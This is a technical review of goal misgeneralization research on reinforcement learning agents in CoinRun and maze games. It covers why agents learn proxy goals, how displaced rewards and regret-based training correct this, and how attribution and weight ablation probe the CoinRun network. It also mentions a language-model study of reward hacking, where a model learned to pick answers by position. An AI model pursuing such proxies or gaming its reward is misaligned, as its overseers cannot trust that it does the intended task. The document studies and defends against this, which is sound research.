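Formal results on goal misgeneralization do not settle which proxy an agent will learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for instance, prove when a policy that pursues the proxy can appear nearly optimal in training, but their model leaves out inductive bias. Langosco's team suggested simplicity, frequency and the network's design as reasons, and each fits some of these tests better than others.

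Simplicity is the most common explanation, but it has more than one meaning. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco proposed that CoinRun agents learn to go right because it is a simple pattern of actions, and they explained going to the corner of the maze the same way. adamShimi objected that getting to a corner is much more complex than always moving right. The objection seems correct, given how many turns the route can take. But both behaviors are simple in what the agent has to perceive, since it can head for the corner or the end of the level without recognizing the cheese or the coin.

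*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post based on a discussion at a summer school, gives a reason why training might favor simple goals. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a goal requires only a few of these to have particular values, the rest can vary freely, so a larger share of possible networks pursues that goal and training is more likely to find one. The post's two contributors call their ideas guesses and ran no experiments. Their CoinRun example is also too easy, because it compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which is the same goal with a step added. The comparison should be with "go to the coin", and it isn't obvious that this takes more parameters than "go to the end".

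Simplicity only partly explains the results of the color test. Color is directly present in the pixels, whereas a network has to work out shape from several pixels together, so simplicity might favor color. It could also explain why an agent relies on a single grid, but not which one, because finding a yellow line is exactly as simple through the red grid as through the green one. The random seed would then determine which grid the agent uses.

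Langosco explains the Keys and Chests result by frequency, arguing that the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests and so has more chances to learn from collecting keys. This might apply early in training, when an unskilled agent picks up keys that it never uses. But a skilled agent in a level full of chests uses nearly every key, so the two events are about equally common. It may be enough that picking up another key was always right in training, so the agent never had to learn when to stop. Frequency might also favor "move right" in CoinRun, where an agent can make progress at almost every step, but it doesn't favor the corner in the maze, because the agent reaches the corner and the cheese only once each per episode. Frequency can't explain a preference for color over shape either, since the yellow line's color and shape appeared together in every maze.

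The network's design matters too, but it doesn't impose a fixed preference for color. Brown and Young trained over 100 agents with convolutional networks to find colored shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of other objects. On average, shape influenced their choices more than color. This agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks but is the opposite of Langosco's result. The images may explain the difference. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, so a cross was easy to tell from a ring, while an object in Langosco's largest mazes was a few colored pixels at most.

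Even in Brown and Young's mazes, the outcome depended on which features were involved. They fitted a model in which training on one object raises the value of others that share its features, and each feature has its own weight. The weight was 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the color of the walls. As these weights suggest, an agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, and an agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things.

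The order of learning may also matter. A commenter on the summer-school post thought it might matter more than the share of possible networks that pursue a given goal. Brown and Young found some support for this by training agents on two targets in succession. After the second stage, the agents were still attracted to features of the first target. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents' attraction to it grew stronger and they learned less about the new features. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. That comparison could partly reflect chance because it involves single agents with one seed each, but the pattern also held on average across the two-stage agents. In CoinRun the target never changed, and nobody chose what the agent would learn first. If it learned early on that going right led to reward,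 it may have had little left to gain from learning about the coin.

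## Training with some rewards displaced

In the relocation tests, researchers moved the reward only after training. If they also move it in some training levels, an agent that pursues the proxy loses reward during training, and the updates can correct the agent. Several teams have varied how often and how far the reward moves. A small share of displaced coins made a large difference in CoinRun, but some maze agents needed many more displaced rewards.

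### Random coins in 2 percent of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. They then tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins. Goal misgeneralization was much rarer when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins than when none did, and higher shares reduced it further.

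The team plotted the rates but didn't list them. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi read the graph as showing that 2 percent cut the rate to about a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2 percent prevents goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which is too strong if a third of the failures remained. They also point out that the original team didn't try shares between 0 and 2 percent, so a smaller share might have worked.

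Two percent of 100,000 training levels is about 2,000 levels, and an agent that ignored the coin would still have gotten the reward in many of them. The standard agent that Armstrong's team tested missed only about 41 percent of randomly placed coins, in some cases because it died. At that rate, ignoring the coin would have made an agent miss the reward in at most about 800 levels, less than 1 percent of its training set.

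Even a few displaced levels can affect what the agent learns because going to the coin also earns the reward in ordinary levels. Training can therefore strengthen the agent's response to coins in the displaced levels without reducing its reward in the others.

In the same graph, adamShimi noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins rose, and suggested in a comment that a few random coins might push the agent toward a more complicated behavior than going right without making it competent at that behavior. Less practice could also contribute to the failures. Taking the coin ends the level, so an agent that reaches one halfway through spends fewer of its 200 million training steps on the hazards near the end.

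The trend is harder to explain because the team counted these failures on the training levels. If those levels included a different share of randomly placed coins for each agent, the levels changed from one agent to the next, and some of the extra failures may come from coins in awkward places.

The trend also affects the main result, since part of the fall in goal misgeneralization could come from agents dying more often on the test levels. The share of coins collected would show how much the agents improved.

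### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues measured this in their replication using the agents' average reward. They varied how far from the end the training coins could be. In one version, the coin's horizontal position was 80, 90 or 100 percent of the level's length, with equal probability. About two-thirds of the training levels therefore had a displaced coin, but the coin was never far from the end.

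Agents trained this way later collected coins anywhere in the level. During training, they had never encountered a coin in the first four-fifths of a level, so they could have learned to look for coins only near the end.

CoinRun's display may explain why they didn't. The image shows only the character's surroundings, so a coin 80 percent of the way through a level can look much the same as one at 40 percent. An agent that has learned to approach the first on sight will probably approach the second too.

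Shah and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the length of training episodes. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. Shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

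The short-episode agents collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so their behavior fell between the intended objective and the proxy. A little more variety in training may move an agent toward the intended objective without getting it all the way there.

### Cheese near the corner

Varying the reward's position helped much less in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the top-right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The team found this somewhat surprising, because going to the exact corner was no longer a reliable way to get the cheese.

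Another proxy still worked. An agent could head for the corner region and look for the cheese there, which earns the full reward whenever the cheese is inside the region, whatever the region's size. Training on a small region therefore penalizes going to the corner square but not searching the top right.

CoinRun agents could have used the equivalent rule, "search the last fifth", but they generalized anyway. The difference from the maze agents may again come from the images. A maze agent sees the whole maze, so the top right is always in about the same part of the image. A CoinRun agent's view moves with the character and does not directly show how far along the level the character is.

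Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a related experiment in a 13 by 13 maze where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In a share of the training levels, it could be anywhere in a square region around that corner. Agents trained on a fixed random mixture of levels did badly when the cheese was away from the corner, for every region size, including the whole maze. The share of levels with displaced cheese was evidently too small for these agents at any distance, so the experiment can't show how much distance mattered.

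### When pursuing the proxy is good enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also worked out in general terms how rare displaced rewards can be before they may no longer affect what the agent learns. They scale the reward so that an agent's return, its total discounted reward in a level, lies between 0 and 1. A level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than *C*. The share of *C*-distinguishing levels is α in the training mixture and rises to β after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

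Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the average return over the training mixture. Since real training never does this perfectly, the team assumes that training finds a policy within a tolerance ε of the best average. They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy everywhere and loses more than β*C* after deployment.

Suppose that 2 percent of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.02), the tolerance is 0.03, *C* is 0.8, and 90 percent of levels after deployment are distinguishing (β = 0.9). A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in 98 percent of the training levels and at most the full return of 1 in the rest:

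training loss ≤ 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02.

This is within the tolerance of 0.03, so training may stop at this policy. After deployment, it can lose far more:

deployment loss > 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the designers raise α to 0.05, the same policy loses more than 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 in training and no longer qualifies. A policy that pursues the proxy in only half of the distinguishing levels might still qualify, because its training loss is at most 0.025. Raising α above the tolerance therefore rules out complete goal misgeneralization before it rules out partial cases.

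The first CoinRun agents were trained with α = 0. The condition then holds even at zero tolerance, so a perfect optimizer could still have produced an agent that runs to the end.

The theorem shows that such a policy is among the acceptable ones, but it does not show that training will find it. Nobody can determine ε from a training run, so the theorem does not predict what percentage of displaced coins will be enough.

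### Training against the worst level

Rare levels have little influence on an average, however badly an agent does in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied an objective based on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy actually gets. Minimax expected regret means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad:

minimize over policies: the maximum over levels of (best possible return − policy's return).

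We can picture this as a game between the agent and a program that picks the training levels. The program looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent learns to reduce its regret there. In the numerical example, the policy that pursues the proxy has a regret above 0.8 in some level. The program can pick that level repeatedly, even if it makes up only a millionth of the original training set.

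The team proves in its second theorem that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return after deployment. If an agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε loses at most ε in each level, and so at most ε in any mixture of levels. With the tolerance of 0.03 from the example, the deployment loss falls from more than 0.72 to at most 0.03.

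Designers don't need to know in advance what the proxy is, but the guarantee has several other conditions:

- The levels met after deployment must be among those that the program can pick. If it can never move the coin, it can't expose an agent that ignores coins.
- The reward must be correct in the unusual levels as well. A designer who never considered a misplaced coin may not have specified the reward properly there.
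- The program must find the levels with the highest regret, or come close. If its choice falls short of the maximum by δ, the possible loss rises to ε + δ.
- Training must bring the agent's worst case within ε of the optimum, which is much harder than getting within ε on average.

The guarantee is also weaker because CoinRun agents see only part of each level. If a path forks and the coin is out of sight, no policy can choose correctly both when the coin is above and when it is below, so some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the minimum regret any policy can achieve is 0.2 on the worst mixture of levels but only 0.05 on the levels after deployment. The agent has no incentive to improve on the easier levels once its regret there is below 0.2. The bound on its loss becomes ε plus the difference between the two minimums, or 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18.

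Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to find an agent's weaknesses by picking the levels with the lowest return. For most training mixtures, the program filled about 80 percent of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of the mazes from the ordinary generator. The agents learned so little that they failed even in ordinary levels. The programs that used regret soon discarded impossible mazes, which have zero regret because no policy could do better there.

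### Thresholds in three maze games

The team tested both objectives in three simple maze games, two closely based on Langosco's corner and key tests. The agents used a similar type of network and were also trained with PPO, but they received the maze as a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a color image. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 percent included for comparison.

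For ordinary training, the team used domain randomization, which draws new levels at random from a fixed mixture. The shares below are the approximate thresholds at which this method stopped producing agents that pursued the proxy.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
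| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

These shares are specific to the setups, because the share of levels needed to correct a proxy depends partly on how strongly the network favors it. In Cheese on a Dish, the grid normally represented the dish in six layers and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues represented the dish in a single layer too, agents were fairly robust even when only a small share of levels had displaced rewards. Adding dish layers made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish.

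Longer training helped a little, which is consistent with the theory if longer training lowers ε. When 0.1 percent of the levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train on them. Prioritized level replay stores only levels produced by the ordinary generator, while ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, the alterations could move a wall or the mouse but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make more versions of a rare distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

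In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods were robust when 1 percent of training levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL did best when the team gave it the exact regret, and was then robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even 1 in 100,000. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training because they ran extra levels to estimate the agent's regret.

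When training included no distinguishing levels, these methods had none to make more common. Agents then generalized correctly only with a version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. Designers therefore still have to include the right feature among those that may vary. Shah and colleagues consider this a core difficulty with diverse training data, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment.

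A good average can also hide particular failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze, kept its layout and starting point fixed, and placed the cheese in each of 122 squares in turn. More advanced methods handled more of these positions, but some agents still did badly at certain ones.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

The team calculated regret exactly by using an algorithm that solves each maze. No such algorithm is available in most environments, so they also tested estimating regret as the highest return any run has achieved in the level so far minus the current policy's average return. This estimate works only if some run has come close to the best possible return.

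In Keys and Chests, the regret estimate was badly wrong. For example, in a level with ten keys and three chests, an agent might spend its time on keys and never open more than one chest. If it opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about two chests. In an ordinary level, the same agent might open three chests on its best run and two on average, giving an estimated regret of one. The program would choose the ordinary level over the one that could correct the agent.

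With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. It also did worse than prioritized level replay, apparently because the bad estimates did more harm when ACCEL had more freedom to copy and alter levels.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses the same minimax game and aims to estimate regret more accurately. Under certain conditions on the reward, if neither the agent nor the program that picks levels can do better by changing strategy alone, the agent must be able to solve every solvable level. Poor regret estimates can prevent training from reaching that point.

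### What the first agents could have learned

The 2 percent result shows that the same kind of network, with the same training method, can learn to recognize coins and go to them in unusual places, so an inability to learn this does not explain the original CoinRun failure. The first agents' training levels did not require this behavior, and displacing a few coins was enough for agents to learn it.

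Language models can misgeneralize in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, published in August 2026, describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training example was factually correct, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

How policies develop during training may help explain why a few displaced rewards have such a large effect. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) developed a theory in which training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They observed such stages in a gridworld, where regret dropped sharply as a measure of complexity rose. If CoinRun agents develop in a similar way, running to the end could be a simple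 policy that leaves almost no regret on ordinary levels. A more complex policy would then offer little improvement until displaced coins raised the regret of running to the end.

None of this shows what the first agents pursued, because Langosco's series consists of separate agents, each trained on its own mixture of levels. We can't tell from an agent trained with randomly placed coins whether one trained without random placement was weakly attracted to coins or ignored them completely.

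Retraining the original agent would not resolve the question either. Brown and Young's maze agents stayed attracted to features of an earlier target. Brown and Young also fitted their model of feature values only to agents trained in one stage, and it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version based only on the last stage predicted them less accurately, so what an agent does after retraining reflects both stages.

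A simplified version of their model shows why the original values are hard to recover. Suppose an agent assigns a value to each of two features, a place and a coin, and training on a target raises the total value of that target's features to 10. Training on a coin that is always in that place could produce any of the three original agents below, depending on which feature the network learns more easily. Each agent then trains on a coin away from the place, with nothing else to attract the agent.

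| Original values | Values after retraining |
|---|---|
| Place 10, coin 0 | Place 10, coin 10 |
| Place 5, coin 5 | Place 5, coin 10 |
| Place 0, coin 10 | Place 0, coin 10 |

All three agents now go to the coin, although one of them originally did not value it. In CoinRun, the end of the level competes with a displaced coin, so retraining might also reduce the agent's attraction to the end and remove more of the evidence. The speed of retraining might be informative, since the third agent has nothing to learn. But it would also depend on how easily the network learns about coins, so researchers would need to compare it with how quickly an agent learns from scratch.

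## What attribution and feature visualization found on ordinary CoinRun levels

Retraining changes an agent, so it gives poor evidence of what the agent pursued before. Researchers can instead examine how the unchanged network computes its outputs. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this with the five-layer CoinRun network on ordinary levels, a year before Langosco's team first reported experiments with moved coins.

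They wanted to know which objects the network detects and how each affects its outputs, and they focused on the value function. Their main tool was attribution, which divides a network output among the pixels or activations that contributed to it.

### Dividing the value estimate among activations

Hilton's team divided the value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer that recognizes objects. This layer, the third of the network's five convolutional layers, has 32 channels. The team found the other layers much harder to interpret. An earlier design with 12 convolutional layers had spread the object features over several of them, so the same tools may be less informative on the larger network that Langosco's team trained.

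A hidden layer splits the network's calculation into two parts. The first part, *A*, turns a screen *x* into the layer's activations, *a* = *A*(*x*). The second part, *F*, turns those activations into the value estimate, so *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)).

A simple form of attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the estimate changes as that activation rises. This can give the wrong answer when an activation's effect levels off. Suppose an activation raises the estimate one for one until it reaches 1, has no further effect beyond that, and is currently 3. Its gradient at 3 is zero, so the simple method attributes nothing to it, although the estimate would be lower without it.

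Integrated gradients, the method the team chose, avoids this by averaging the gradient over a path. The path starts with every activation in the layer at zero and scales them all up together until they reach their actual strengths. If α is the fraction of the path covered, then

attribution to activation *i* = *a*ᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*a*ᵢ)(α*a*) dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives 1, the full amount by which the activation raised the estimate.

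The attributions also add up to a known total. As α increases, each activation grows at the rate *a*ᵢ, so by the chain rule the estimate changes at the rate

d*F*(α*a*)/dα = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ × (∂*F*/∂*a*ᵢ)(α*a*).

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives *F*(*a*) − *F*(0), which is *V*(*x*) − *F*(0), on the left and the sum of all the attributions on the right. The attributions therefore account for the whole difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation at zero. The team evaluated the gradient at ten points along the path, so the equality is approximate.

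Hilton and colleagues describe positive attribution as "good news" and negative attribution as "bad news". Both are relative to the baseline *F*(0), the value estimate when the whole layer is set to zero, which in this network was of the same order of magnitude as the average value estimate. Setting a layer to zero differs from deleting an object from the game, so the attribution to a coin doesn't measure how much the estimate would fall if the coin disappeared.

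The method can also give results that are hard to interpret. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* applies integrated gradients to a network that classifies photographs. The network labels four example images correctly and confidently, yet some attributions highlight pixels that seem to have little to do with the label.

### From channels to labeled features

Integrated gradients produces a number for every channel at every position on the screen. To reduce these to a few features, Hilton's team used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They sampled a few thousand screens from the agent's play and built a matrix with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each channel. NMF approximates this matrix as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

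*M* ≈ *W* × *H*.

Each row of *H* is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels. *W* gives the strength of each direction at each position.

Attributions can be negative, which NMF does not allow, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. For example, a position with attributions of 0.03 and −0.02 for two channels would become one row with 0.03 and 0, and another with 0 and 0.02.

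The team also applied NMF directly to the activations to find what the layer responds to, whether or not the response affects the value estimate. Applying NMF to attributions picked out more important features when the team wanted only a few directions. With either version, most directions were close to a single channel, so NMF mainly selected the channels that mattered.

NMF produces directions without labels, so the researchers labeled them by hand, using small patches cut from the sampled screens where each direction was strongest. The labels for sixteen directions based on activations included coins, buzzsaws, short and long walls, the ends of platforms, and the edges of boxes. When the team reduced the attributions to four directions, the labels were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and agents or enemies moving right.

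A label based on the strongest examples can be too narrow. The patches for one direction all contained buzzsaws, but the direction also responds to many platforms without buzzsaws. The team labeled it "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

A direction can also respond to different things in different parts of the screen. The squares showing the character's speed are always in the top left, so the same direction can respond to speed there and to an object elsewhere. The researchers checked for this by finding the example that activated each direction most strongly at each position. The coin direction responded to coins, but in the top left corner it also responded strongly to the square that turns white when the character runs right at full speed.

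The left half of this display was mostly blank because coins never appear in the left half of the screen on ordinary levels. The sampled screens therefore gave no evidence of how the network would respond to a coin the character had already passed.

### Why generated images showed only clouds of color

Hilton and colleagues first tried to label features by generating images. This form of feature visualization starts with random noise, then repeatedly calculates and applies pixel changes that make a chosen part of the network respond more strongly. It works well for networks that classify photographs, but for the CoinRun network it produced only shapeless clouds of color in every layer after the first.

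The team tried many changes, but none noticeably improved the results. They shifted the image by larger or smaller random amounts between steps, penalized extreme colors, and generated images for NMF directions instead of single neurons. They also retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated pictures for its objects, added noise to the screens, and briefly tried training on images designed to fool the network.

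Their explanation is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. The game draws its objects from a small set of pictures, so a network can recognize a coin from a small arrangement of colored pixels if nothing else in the game contains it. This shortcut works on real game screens, but feature visualization searches all possible images, and many meaningless ones could trigger the same response.

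Patches from real screens avoid this problem because they stay within the images the network was trained on. But if two things always appear together in the game, they also appear together in the patches, and a person may label the wrong one.

### What raised and lowered the value estimate

The team built a display that replays an episode and marks the positive and negative attribution on each screen. Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies and buzzsaws. It was also highly concentrated. On one hand-picked screen, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80 percent of the total absolute attribution.

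The display helped the researchers explain some of the agent's rare deaths. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the character was in the air. The network had no memory of earlier screens, so it had no information about the hidden buzzsaw. By the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the character had drifted too far right to avoid it.

"Understanding RL Vision" looked for errors in the value function by searching for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one such moment, the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, for a coin.

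With a discount of 0.999 per step, and if the agent were certain to survive, an estimate of 95 percent would correspond to a coin about 51 steps away (0.999⁵¹ ≈ 0.95), and 98 percent to one about 20 steps away. The false coin therefore raised the estimate about as much as moving the end of the level 31 steps closer would have.

In another case, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent for one step because the network misclassified its own character as a buzzsaw. The character was dressed in gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the character accounted for most of the drop. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

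The false coin is good evidence that something resembling a coin can raise the value estimate, but weaker evidence about the effect of a coin without a wall nearby, because the shape was beside a wall, as real coins are. The team also warns that attribution behaves strangely on screens with extreme outputs. On the screen with the false buzzsaw, most features had significant positive and negative attribution, and part of the total fell outside the labeled directions.

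### Removing a feature from the weights

An attribution map might be misleading, so Hilton's team also removed one direction at a time from the network and checked whether the agent became worse at handling the object that direction was supposed to detect.

The edit works through the weights of the next layer. If *v* is the direction to remove, the team multiplied those weights by the matrix

*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖²,

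where *I* leaves every channel unchanged and the second term subtracts whatever lies along *v*. Suppose there are three channels with activations of 4, 7 and 2, and *v* consists only of the middle channel. The next layer then receives 4, 0 and 2. Since most of the real directions were close to a single channel, the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

The policy and the value function share the layers after the edit, so the edit affects both. It therefore tests behavior better than attribution to the value function, which does not determine the agent's actions.

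The team tested each network on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the character had hit:

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
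| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other deaths nearly unchanged, so the label correctly identified a feature that affects the agent's actions. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies also had a targeted effect, though deaths from right-moving enemies rose too, probably because enemies can turn around before they hit the character.

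Making buzzsaws invisible raised the rate of buzzsaw deaths by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.39 points. The edit therefore had about 39 percent of the effect of full blindness to buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50 percent before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display did not identify.

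The same could be true of coins, but the team did not report removing the coin direction. Testing this would also have required a measure other than success rate. An agent that can't detect buzzsaws runs into them and dies, but one that can't detect coins may still run to the end of an ordinary level and touch the coin there. If removing the coin direction had left the success rate unchanged, that could mean either that the agent had never used the coin or that it normally went for the coin but had a second reason to keep going right.

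### A coin and a wall that always appear together

Hilton and colleagues noticed that attribution sometimes had the wrong sign. On one screen, the buzzsaw direction had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. Their best guess was that the network had learned from features that occur together, either neighboring pixels or larger things such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level.

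They illustrated this with a simple example. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 points for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. If *p* is the number of points for the coin and *q* the number for the wall, training on ordinary levels requires only that

*p* + *q* = 2.

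Any pair of numbers with this sum gives the same estimate, and so the same training error, on every screen where the coin and the wall appear together. Training on those screens gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. In the real game, the coin and the wall may come into view a few steps apart, which would provide a little information to separate them.

If the network adds its features together, attribution can reveal which pair it learned. It would show +1 and +1 in one network and +3 and −1 in the other. But networks can also combine features in ways that attribution cannot reveal on ordinary levels. For example, a network might add 2 points only if it detects a coin and a wall together. If *c* and *w* are the strengths of the two detections, the network computes *F* = 2*cw*. Integrated gradients scales both up together from 0 to 1, so the gradient for each rises from 0 to 2 and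 averages 1. Each feature therefore receives 1 point, just as it would in a network that adds 1 point for each.

| How the network computes the rise | Attribution to coin | Attribution to wall | Rise for a coin with no wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin, 1 for the wall | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 for the coin, −1 for the wall | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| 2 only if both are present | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 for the wall, nothing for the coin | 0 | +2 | 0 |

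In the third network, a coin has positive attribution on every ordinary level, but it would stop affecting the estimate if it were moved away from the wall. The yellow-brown shape in the background was also next to a wall, so it is consistent with a rule that depends on the wall.

Even if a network's value estimate rises for a coin wherever it appears, the agent may not seek coins. The value function is trained to predict reward, and on ordinary levels a visible coin means the reward is near. If a coin is visible 20 steps ahead and no hazards remain, an agent that heads for coins and one that heads for the end wall will both touch it in 20 steps. The correct value estimate for both is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent of the reward. Training should teach both value functions to respond to the coin, so positive attribution to coins is no evidence for one agent over the other.

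The researchers' display also applied the same method to the policy. On ordinary levels, this would run into a similar problem. If the coin made the network more likely to choose "right", the network might have learned either to approach coins or to go right when a coin appears. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the coin is never on the left.

This network's behavior shows that the distinction matters. When jbkjr and Langosco moved the coin, the agent ran past it, even though Hilton's team had found a direction for coins in the network and positive attribution to them. The team behind the relocation tests also applied the same attribution tools to levels with moved coins. Neel Nanda, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, asked in *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* whether researchers could have predicted the failure from the network's internals, and listed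 the question as an open problem.

### Varied levels and interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues found clear labels for many features in the third layer but could interpret few elsewhere in the network. They noticed that this layer detects the locations of objects, which CoinRun's level generator also varies. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that features tend to be interpretable at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level.

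They reason that a network trained on a narrow range of situations can memorize them. A network that has to handle many layouts does better with general features, such as a detector for buzzsaws anywhere on the screen, and people can recognize such features more easily. CoinRun varies little at other levels of abstraction, with few visual patterns for the early layers to distinguish and only a few simple rules of motion for the later ones.

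The team tested the idea by training two networks on each of seven sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features from each network, considering whether each feature responded consistently to the same kind of object and whether its attribution made sense. The table below shows the average results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
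|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.75–52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.25–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.75–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.75–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96.25% |

All the networks completed more than 99 percent of their training levels but differed in how well they handled new ones. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left. Its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

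The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5 percent and the other gave 8.75 percent. They didn't know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of its value estimates. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

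The failed attempts to generate images also complicate the hypothesis. Retraining with randomly generated pictures increased the visual variety but didn't improve the images. The team suggests that variety may help only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained toy models, much simpler than the CoinRun network, on data sets of different sizes. The models stored individual data points when they had little data and general features when they had more. This supports the idea that limited data lead to memorization, but the toy models did not play games or process images. Two of the researchers, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, had also worked on the CoinRun study.

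If the diversity hypothesis is right, a feature labeled "coin" may not work the same way in places where coins never appeared during training, even if the network trained on many ordinary levels.

### Later studies of CoinRun agents

Hilton's method depends on people at several points. *Critic Guided Segmentation of Rewarding Objects in First-Person Views* (2021) criticizes it for needing human knowledge of the game to select the right attributions, and because nobody had shown that it works in more complicated 3D games. The paper presents another method that uses a value function to locate rewarding objects, and this method was part of the winning entry in a Minecraft competition. If such a method relies on what predicts reward, it could also highlight objects that merely accompany the reward.

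In 2024, Hilton wrote notes on a "basis-invariant" version of attribution, whose results do not depend on which axes describe the activations. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) draws on these notes in its work on Atari agents.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five kinds of CoinRun agent. One used PPO, and another used DQN, which learns how much reward to expect from each action. The other three received an extra curiosity reward when part of their network made a wrong prediction, which encouraged them to visit unfamiliar situations.

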